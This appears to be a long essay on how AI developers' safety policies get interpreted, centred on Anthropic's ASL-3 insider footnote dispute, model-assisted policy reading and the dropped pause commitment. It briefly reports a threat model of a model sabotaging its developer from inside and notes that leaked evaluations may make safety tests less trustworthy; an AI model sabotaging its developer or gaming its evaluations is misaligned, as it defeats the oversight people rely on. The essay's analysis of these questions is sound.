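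But Scalia didn't think a textual reading had to be the most literal one. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Court upheld a longer sentence for "using" a firearm in a drug crime, although the defendant had only offered to swap the gun for cocaine. Scalia dissented, pointing out that someone who asks whether you use a cane isn't asking whether you display your grandfather's walking stick in the hall.

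John Manning, a law professor on the textualist side, argued in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006) that textualists also consult context and purposivists also start from the words. They disagree about which context should take priority when there is a conflict. Textualists favor evidence of how a reasonable person would use the words in that setting, while purposivists favor evidence of how a reasonable person would deal with the problem.

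Manning also defended textualism because laws are often compromises, and a judge who pushes a law further towards its purpose may undo the bargain that got it passed. Interpreting a safety framework by its purpose could also undo a compromise, since people at Anthropic approved the ASL-3 security standard with two different understandings of it.

### How people apply such rules

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested the philosophers' disagreement on ordinary people in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Participants read about acts that broke a rule's words, its purpose, both or neither, and judged whether the person had broken the rule. The theories differ on the acts that broke only the words or only the purpose, like Fuller's truck.

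Both the words and the purpose affected people's judgments, but the words counted for more. Participants gave the purpose more weight when the researchers encouraged a quick, intuitive answer, and kept closer to the words when the conditions encouraged analysis. This is slightly at odds with the view that textual reading is the lazy option. It also suggests that a careful policy team with plenty of time may read provisions more literally.

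A larger study, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022) by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, found the same general preference for a rule's letter in surveys across 15 countries, although its strength varied a lot by country. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople. The researchers also had pairs of people who could not talk to each other play a game in which they earned more by interpreting a rule the same way. That incentive pushed players towards the literal meaning, which is easiest for strangers to agree on.

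Successors who can't ask the drafters anything are in a similar position, but unlike the participants in these studies, a new employee at an AI company often can't work out what a rule is for. The experiments therefore probably understate how much people rely on a provision's wording when they don't know its purpose.

### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard promises to make the company highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. In its list of covered attackers, "internal employees" carries a footnote, and Anthropic rewrote that footnote between versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy:

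| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definitions | None | A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights; a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access |

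In March, the standard excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. From May, it excluded insiders who met either condition. The new definition also based sophistication on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer with standing access to the right servers counts as a sophisticated insider, and a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as a basic one.

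On its public update page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The company activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the revision took effect.

An outside critic objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The critic asked why the company would change the March standard if its controls already met it, but allowed that there could be innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

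The critic also objected to the size of the change. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights", and it might have been a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into companies by hijacking employees' accounts, so it's doubtful that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime without being fairly well protected against its own engineers. Employees could also no longer check the company's security simply by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights.

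Anthropic defended the exclusion in its changelog using its biological threat model, in which theft by a few employees matters much less than a universal jailbreak. It gave a separate argument for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic thought the main danger in that case was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

The critic replied that a stolen model of that kind could speed up research at a less careful developer. The ASL-3 security rules also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including ones much more capable than Opus 4.

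Whether the revision was minor depends partly on whether one reads the standard by its words or by its purpose. The wording changed a lot, since an exclusion that had covered only skilled state spies came to cover everyone with access to certain systems. Given the purpose in the changelog, "minor" is still a fair description, because the change barely affects the risk from amateurs with biological weapons. But a reader of the update page would need to know that purpose already to see why.

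### Are cloud companies' staff insiders?

The footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued from the text that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety.

Habryka's argument started from the list of attackers, which includes "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, so they host its weights in their data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered the company's own spies to take the weights, they would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, although at huge risk to the company's reputation.

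This conclusion would not hold if one of Anthropic's exclusions applied, but Habryka argued that neither did. The first covers about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks from unknown software flaws. A company does not need such an attack to steal weights from a machine in its own building, and if Google and Amazon counted as such groups, it would be hard to keep the list to ten. The second covers sophisticated insiders, but everyone Habryka had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

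He didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and had long considered its security promises unrealistically aggressive. He objected that the company's practice didn't match what it had written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He later told Habryka briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern.

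Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January, gave a fuller answer based on the threat model. For models at this level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat, and that theft by a cloud company didn't add much to it. He also thought "insider" was a natural word for anyone with authorised access, whichever company employs them, because such people are hard to stop for the same reasons. He conceded that his reading might be idiosyncratic and that his view of the threat models had influenced it.

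Habryka then estimated that Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. If both guesses are right, Karnofsky's definition excludes 20 to 60 times as many people as Habryka had expected. Both figures come from Habryka, and neither is based on a staff list. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure, saying he expected most of the people covered to be inside Anthropic and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

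Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, not authorised access to the weights. A data centre manager has the kind of access to those systems that a thief would need. Karnofsky answered that he had been assuming authorised access to the weights themselves, and was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the footnote used different words.

This is probably the clearest public sign that an AI developer has lost the reason behind a provision. The footnote was six months old and Karnofsky was about to lead development of the policy's next version, but his colleagues couldn't tell him why somebody had chosen that phrase. He may have asked the wrong people, or the drafter may have written it quickly without a particular reason, in which case no reason was lost. Either way, the company based its November reading of the phrase on what Karnofsky thought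 it was for.

His clarification also narrowed the exclusion. If a sophisticated insider must have authorised access to the weights, then a technician who only has physical access to the machines isn't one, and Anthropic has to be protected against that technician. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic had that protection, though he said that it wasn't his decision and that he didn't know every detail.

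From then on, the disagreement was mostly about facts that no method of interpretation could settle. Another commenter explained that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff could not access customers' data, and that NCC Group, a security firm, had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also mentioned an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist such attackers, which he took as a sign that data centres couldn't yet do so.

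### What each reading gives

Both men agree about most possible thieves:

| Who tries to steal the weights | Habryka's reading of the text | Karnofsky's reading from the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer with standing access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| An Anthropic employee with no such access | In scope | In scope |
| A cloud technician who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | In scope, as an outsider | In scope, for lack of authorised access |
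| Spies acting for a cloud company's senior executive | In scope, as corporate espionage | Out of scope at first; later unclear, because it depends on who has authorised access |

The textual reading works well on the last row. If Anthropic had worried only about terrorists, it would have had little reason to list corporate espionage teams, and a textualist is reluctant to read part of a list as having no effect. Version 2.2 also requires the company to document how models meet the security criteria in a partner's environment, so Anthropic clearly expected the standard to apply there.

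A literal reading works badly for the definition of a sophisticated insider. Anyone who types a question into Claude is using a system that processes model weights, so almost every Anthropic employee would count as a sophisticated insider, and the promise to protect against basic insiders would cover almost nobody. Fuller's sleeping passenger illustrates the same problem. Scalia would have rejected the literal reading too, but it's much harder to choose among the sensible readings, because the wording allows several. "Access" could mean logging in to a server, copying the file that holds the weights, or being able to physically handle the hardware.

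Reading for purpose does not solve the problem, because there is more than one purpose to choose from. In its changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. The people at other companies number in the thousands and are not Anthropic's employees, so this purpose supports Habryka. But the same entry concerns amateurs getting hold of an unguarded model, and Amazon is unlikely to steal Claude and pass it to terrorists, which supports Karnofsky. The more general purpose of a security standard, preventing theft, supports Habryka again.

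Habryka and Karnofsky each used more than one method. Habryka argued mainly from the words, but he also argued that the broad reading led to absurd results. Under that reading, he claimed, Anthropic could send its weights to a rival's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them, and still meet its standard. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic would still treat such a theft as a security incident. He relied mainly on the threat model, but also looked up how security professionals use the word "insider". Manning would have expected this mix, since he thought both camps use the same evidence but rank it differently.

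### Reading without the drafters

When the people who knew a provision's purpose leave, its wording remains. A new Responsible Scaling Officer in 2030 could easily look up "insider", but might have no way to recover a conversation about which attackers mattered. Memory loss therefore pushes an organization towards reading provisions by their words, whether or not anybody there prefers to.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) withholds the details of the biological threat models Anthropic prioritised, so as not to encourage attempts at misuse. Anthropic also keeps a confidential list of the specific weapons capabilities that concern it. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it already means that only the company can fully interpret its rules by their purpose. Habryka spoke to between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and reported that no one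 outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading of the footnote natural. If the company's successors know only what outsiders know now, they will probably read the footnote as outsiders do.

Reading a provision by its words would be an improvement in some ways, because a textual reading is easier to predict and a company can't adjust it each time a rule becomes inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes AI companies' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed.

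The second half of that prediction is a strong argument for reading by purpose, since a company that followed only the words would release the dangerous model. Still, Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because that is what a commitment is for. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a particular model is waiting for release.

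A successor can also interpret a provision by its purpose without knowing what the drafters intended. Henry Hart and Sacks told judges to attribute a reasonable aim to the law, and a new employee could do the same with a safety framework. But what seems reasonable to that employee will depend on what the company believes by then. Suppose the company has decided that theft by its cloud partners is too unlikely to worry about. A successor who asks what sensible drafters would have meant by "insiders" will naturally conclude that they meant to leave the partners out. The successor will feel loyal to the drafters even while relying on a purpose the successor supplied.

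Something like this may have happened with Karnofsky. He did early work on responsible scaling but had not yet joined Anthropic when it wrote its list of attackers into version 2.0. He told Habryka that he would push for the next version to fit what he thought was important for the threat model. Because he said openly that this was his own opinion, other people could argue with it. A successor who had forgotten the difference between their own opinion and the provision's original intent might make the same change and call it a clarification.

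The recorded reasons for a provision can also change. In May 2025, Anthropic said that the threat models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and state attackers. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it kept sophisticated insiders outside the ASL-3 standard but explained that defending against them and against state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, since a defence can be both unnecessary and too difficult.

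But a later reader who knew only the 2025 reason would revisit the exclusion when models became more dangerous to steal, while one who knew only the 2026 reason would revisit it when the security team could manage more.

Copying has also blurred the definition. One appendix of the Risk Report describes the excluded group as "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to the relevant systems. A footnote on the next page adds people who can request temporary access. The difference is probably accidental, but a careful textual reader could spend a long time trying to interpret it. Neither passage specifies whether cloud company staff belong to the excluded group, which Habryka had asked three months earlier.

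Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy, which settles who resolves such questions but not how they should decide. Under version 2.2, the company also aimed to clarify any unintentional ambiguity in its next update. This assumes that the officer can tell accidental ambiguity from deliberate ambiguity, which requires someone to remember the drafting.

Karnofsky instead concluded from the dispute that the policy had become too detailed. Anthropic has since moved toward less detail. It found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe what sort of argument a developer should make about risk and which attackers it should address. An outsider can check whether a company has put in place two-person approval for access to the weights, but deciding whether an argument about risk is good enough takes more judgment and more knowledge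 of what worried the drafters. A rule that names the attackers also records part of its own purpose, however, so the new approach could either increase or reduce reliance on institutional memory, depending on how much detail Anthropic writes down.

### Language models as readers of policies

Both sides in the insider dispute looked for a neutral source on what the word meant. Karnofsky searched the web for "insider risk" and opened the first authoritative-looking result, a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. That can include contractors and vendors. A commenter checked a report on securing model weights that Anthropic's policy cites as guidance, and found that the report almost always used "insider" to mean employees, although one passage gave employees only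 as an example.

Habryka gave the policy to Claude, which agreed with him about both exclusions, and later to Google's Gemini Pro, which concluded that data centre staff were vendors and not insiders. He then said he hadn't met a single language model that found Karnofsky's reading natural.

Claude sided against the company that made it, which gives its answer some weight. But Gemini's answer was more confident than the evidence allowed. It stated that Anthropic *defines* insiders as internal employees, when the policy contains no such definition. Gemini inferred one from the footnote about insiders, which is attached to the words "internal employees". That inference is reasonable, but so is the opposite view that "insiders" has its usual meaning in the security industry.

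Habryka's question to Gemini, whether data centre staff would count as insiders, was also about the wording, so it favoured a textual reading. Karnofsky might have asked whether a standard with a threat model about terrorists was meant to stop theft by a cloud company, and a chatbot could have agreed with him just as readily.

Judges have begun to consult models in the same way. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He suggested that models might help find the ordinary meaning of words because they are trained on so much ordinary writing. In a later case that year, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. The answers differed in wording but had a common core, which he found reassuring.

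*Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min, Waldon and Schneider, 2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal interpretation could lead a model to a very different conclusion. It also found that the models' judgments matched people's only weakly to moderately. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) reached a similar result and warned that a judge who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until a model gave it.

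Newsom's test and these studies are compatible. Repeating one question measures whether a model answers consistently, and rewording it measures whether the answer depends on who asks. The second measurement matters more in a dispute like Habryka's. The studies used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent, but their answers will still depend on the question they are asked.

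The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model review a draft of the August 2026 Risk Report before publication. The company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

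The model began with its conflict of interest, writing that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, then criticised it on three points:

- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed.
- Some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
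- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic published the review, called the criticisms fair, and said that with more time it would have addressed the first two in more detail. Mowshowitz, an outside reader of the report, worried that training might have made the company's tests less trustworthy, and noted that Claude's review raised the same concern.

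The model also reported that Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This is its most interesting finding for institutional memory, because a changelog entry usually leaves out such disagreements. If a model can recover them from old messages in under half an hour, a successor in 2030 could ask one what the drafters of the insider footnote were arguing about in May 2025. That would work only if the company had kept the messages and the drafters had argued in writing, not just in conversation.

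The review covered a risk assessment, not a disputed provision, so it doesn't show that a model can recover intent. Anthropic also chose the question, the documents and the reviewer. The Next Web pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the report but hadn't.

Models are also replaced. Anthropic listed 19 Claude models released up to February 2026, and each new one might read an old provision differently from the last. Choi found that the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot can shift its interpretation of words away from how people use them. AI developers do this training themselves, so a developer that relies on its own model to interpret its safety framework has some control over how that model reads it, even if nobody intends to use that control.

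A developer could limit these problems by asking several companies' models about a disputed provision, using each side's wording of the question, and saving the full answers with the model versions. Habryka did part of this when he asked both Claude and Gemini. He also offered to bet on what a neutral third party would conclude, and put his chance of winning at 75%.

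## Whether the drafters' intent should bind their successors

Habryka's bet was about what a footnote meant. Even if everyone had agreed on the meaning, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to go on following it. Successors who recover the purpose of an old provision need some further reason to obey it. People who argue about this appeal to three different authorities:

- the drafters' private intent, or what they had in mind when they wrote the provision
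- the public meaning of the text, or what staff, officials and other readers reasonably took it to promise
- the present judgment of the people now in charge about what is safe

These authorities disagree about Anthropic's pause commitment, its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023, led the rewrite and explained in detail what he had originally wanted. The dispute that followed was about the provision's intent, and one of the idea's originators was present for it.

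### Arguments for binding

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known argument for binding one's future self in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore any order to release him. Elster used the term precommitment for steps people take now to stop themselves from acting on bad judgment they expect to have later.

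AI developers face a similar temptation when they have a powerful model ready and a rival about to release one. The people who wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023 weren't under that pressure. On this argument, successors should defer to them even if the successors know more.

Ulysses's plan to have himself tied to the mast worked because his crew controlled the ropes and couldn't hear the Sirens' song, but an AI company can rewrite its own policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who is under as much commercial pressure as anyone, helps propose changes, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are the closest equivalent to his crew.

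Elster later became more sceptical about applying the idea of self-binding to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he cited the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. Staff who worried about catastrophe may likewise have wanted safety frameworks to bind colleagues who worried less. The pause commitment would then have been one faction's victory rather than the company's self-control, though it could still have been a good rule.

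A second argument for binding successors is that other people relied on the promise. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of that commitment. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

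People can't rely on an intention that drafters kept to themselves, so reliance is a reason to follow a provision's public meaning over the drafters' private intent. Contract law is similar. In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that the usual meaning of a party's words would bind him even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else. By that standard, Anthropic can't excuse itself by showing that a drafter privately intended a looser arrangement. But footnotes are part of the public text, so people who rely on the text have to accept them too.

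### Arguments against binding

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that a legislature has no single intent for anyone to obey. His point comes from the mathematics of voting. Suppose three drafters have to choose between a strict pause, a pause with an escape clause, and no pause at all:

| Drafter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
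|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict pause | Escape clause | No pause |
| B | Escape clause | No pause | Strict pause |
| C | No pause | Strict pause | Escape clause |

Drafter C would prefer to promise nothing and thinks a promise with a loophole is the worst option, because the company gets credit for a sacrifice it may never make.

Suppose a provision has three drafters, A, B and C. A and C prefer a strict pause to an escape clause, A and B prefer an escape clause to no pause, and B and C prefer no pause to a strict one. Whatever the group adopts, a majority would prefer another option, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the drafters first choose between the strict pause and the escape clause, the strict pause wins and then loses to no pause. If they first choose between the escape clause and no pause, the escape clause wins and then loses to the strict pause. The group therefore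 had no overall preference for a successor to discover.

This is possible but not inevitable. Many groups have preferences that aren't circular, and a chief executive can settle a disagreement without a vote. Still, the two understandings of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard show that colleagues can approve the same text for different reasons.

Paul Brest, an American law professor, criticised the search for the original intent behind the US Constitution in *The Misconceived Quest for the Original Understanding* (1980). A judge who tries to find that intent has to decide whose intentions count, work out how to combine them, and guess what those people would have thought about situations they never imagined. Brest also pointed out that the adopters had intentions about how others should interpret their words, and may not have intended a search for their private thoughts.

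Anthropic's drafters expected their successors to change the text, which complicates any attempt to hold the company to their intent. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that introduced the general idea, the only condition on changes is that they not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic described its own approach as iterative. Successors can therefore revise the text and still be faithful to the drafters' intent.

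Brest also objected to the authority of the dead over the living. He wrote that later generations never consented to the Constitution, and that those who did are "dead and gone". Thomas Jefferson had made the same complaint in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He used mortality tables to estimate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that long. Staff turn over faster than citizens do. At the departure rates implied by SignalFire's estimates, half of OpenAI's staff on a given day would have left within three and a half years, and half of Anthropic's within six.

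The objection is weaker for a company than for a country, though, because people can read an AI developer's safety policy before joining, whereas nobody chooses where to be born. The company that made the promise also still exists, even if the employees who wrote it have left.

The last argument against binding successors is that the facts change. METR's essay assumed that tests could show fairly clearly when a model had become too dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm but late enough for a company to persuade governments to act. He expects the uncertainty Anthropic encountered in its biology tests to last a long time.

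Anthropic also argued that a developer achieves little by pausing alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's warning that this "could result in a world that is less safe" if less careful developers carried on. But people had made this argument in 2023, and the drafters had written a provision to deal with it.

### How the escape clause changed

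An escape clause lets a developer loosen its commitments under stated conditions, usually because rivals haven't made the same commitments. Anthropic's pause commitment had an escape clause from the beginning, but its conditions became much easier to meet.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its commitments only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the company's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, when AI could help with the defence. *Responsible Scaling*, an early outside review from the think tank IAPS, called this "a narrow case".

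METR's essay, published a week later, had a wider clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

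Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause appears in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, two pages after the promise to pause. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

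OpenAI added a similar clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

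The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case. Suppose that a careless but well-meaning rival releases a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, and puts no classifier guards on it:

| Text | May a developer weaken its own guards in response? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | No, because the rival isn't a clearly bad actor and a weaker chatbot is no defence |
| METR's essay, September 2023 | Only as a last resort, after admitting that its own scaling is unsafe |
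| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Possibly, if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Possibly, if its guards stay stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No, because it promises to keep ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do |

The last row shows that version 3.0 is firmer than version 2.2 on existing safeguards, which is surprising because most people regard it as the weaker policy. Anthropic removed the promise about future safeguards. GovAI explains that the old policy started from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if rivals lagged behind, while the new one starts lower and rises if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

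The reason for the clause changed along with its wording. In 2023 it existed so that a responsible company could help defend the world against a reckless one. By 2024 the reason was that Anthropic would add little to a risk that a rival had already created. Only the second reason would justify weakening safeguards because a competitor had done so. Many of the people who worked on the first version were presumably still at Anthropic when it made this change.

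In its proposal, METR wanted the developer to declare its own scaling unsafe, but Anthropic's later clause promised only to acknowledge the risk from AI systems in general, "including ours".

### What the pause commitment was for

Karnofsky explained his view on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, speaking for himself and not for METR or Anthropic. He had wanted policies like Anthropic's to push companies to build safeguards by making it embarrassing to fall short, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had always thought of the first policy as a draft, and said he would have pushed for something far less ambitious if he had known how reluctant people would be to accept changes. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves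 to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

METR's essay is better evidence than a recollection because it was written at the time, and it supports Karnofsky on several points. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, presented them as a first step towards regulation, and included the escape clause. But one of its five tests of a good policy was whether the developer was prepared to pause. METR thought a company might commit to an indefinite pause over the most dangerous capabilities, and hoped that adopting a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of how the company would behave.

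Karnofsky was also only one of the idea's originators. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of its content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, because developers would either manage a danger or pause when their protections were clearly inadequate. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. Pausing seems to have been more central to his version of the idea than to Karnofsky's, although he too placed it alongside regulation.

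Some outsiders saw the pause as the core of the idea. Mowshowitz disliked the name "responsible scaling" and said in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that he would accept "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead.

Habryka objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that this promise had never been firm, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. None of them had said that it applied only if other companies adopted similar policies. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, saying his comments had been clear and consistent.

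Another critic doubted even that, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which describes companies delaying AI development if needed to get safeguards ready. Karnofsky replied by quoting its later passage about escape clauses. The exchange shows that a reader's understanding of the report can depend heavily on which passage they remember.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was one of the policy's early public defenders. His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) described companies committing to stop scaling at particular capability levels and to resume only when they met particular safety targets. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said the old policy had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation. He now thought that extremely unlikely, so he agreed that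 people should put less faith in the original plan, and he saw version 3.0 as a shift to relying on transparency.

Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, pausing really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky thought "we can revise anytime" was a poor description of a change he had started pushing for a year earlier.

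GovAI's researchers thought the commitment had always been conditional and had never expected Anthropic to pause, but they thought the company had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative but improved as they looked more closely at the new Risk Reports and safety goals.

Habryka and Karnofsky could both be right, because an originator can think of a policy as a flexible draft while colleagues sincerely describe it as a firm promise. Both accounts rely on memory, Habryka's of private conversations and Karnofsky's of his own thinking. Habryka was also a longstanding critic of the policy's name and of some of Anthropic's promises, and Karnofsky has a personal stake in the company's success because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

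Karnofsky also wasn't working at Anthropic when it adopted the first version. His recollection is good evidence of what the general idea was for, but weaker evidence of what the company's drafters meant by their text. Perhaps the employees who reassured Habryka had never noticed the escape clause, or had forgotten it. If so, institutional memory of the exception failed, though the staff still remembered the rule.

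### Three verdicts on dropping the promise

Private intent gives no clear answer. Karnofsky's would permit Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, while Christiano's probably makes that harder to justify.

The public meaning of version 2.2 gives a firmer answer. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, the company would "pause training" until that security was in place and sufficient. It also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses. A reasonable reader would take this as a promise to pause unless Anthropic changed the policy through the ordinary procedure or used the escape clause, which required it to acknowledge the risk and lobby the government.

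Anthropic replaced the whole document instead of using the escape clause. The text allowed this, but it let the company leave without meeting the clause's strict conditions. Those conditions aren't much of a constraint if a company can avoid them by replacing the document.

Karnofsky's defence was that he expected invoking the clause to alarm nobody and to teach rivals that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. GovAI agreed that the clause would have given Anthropic a bad incentive to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

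Whether present judgment should prevail depends on why it differs from the judgment of 2023. If Anthropic had learned something, the drafters' successors should act on it. If it was responding to temptation, they should keep the commitment, because precommitments are meant to guard against temptation. Both were probably true, since by 2026 the company knew far more about the limits of its tests and also had far more to lose from a long pause.

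Karnofsky's strongest point is that the promise itself distorted the company's judgment. Staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to pause, possibly for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a precommitment works badly when the people it binds also decide whether the danger has arrived.

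That argument supports having someone else make the assessment as much as it supports dropping the promise. Version 3.0 moved a little in that direction by requiring outside reviews of some Risk Reports, but only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky's reason for this limit was that the company had hardly any experience with such reviews and still had to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

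Of a provision's public meaning, its drafters' private intent, and the company's present judgment, only the first can be checked by outsiders, so it seems the best guide to what the company owes while the provision is in force. The company has to use its present judgment to decide whether the provision should change. The drafters' private intent matters mainly as evidence, since a company that knows what a provision was for can explain what it gives up by changing it.

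### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped the promise but paused anyway nine months later. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the industry to slow down and announced several measures that news reports sometimes conflated.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse, which Amodei said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Fortune, 2026) reports that it separately delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and might extend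 the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

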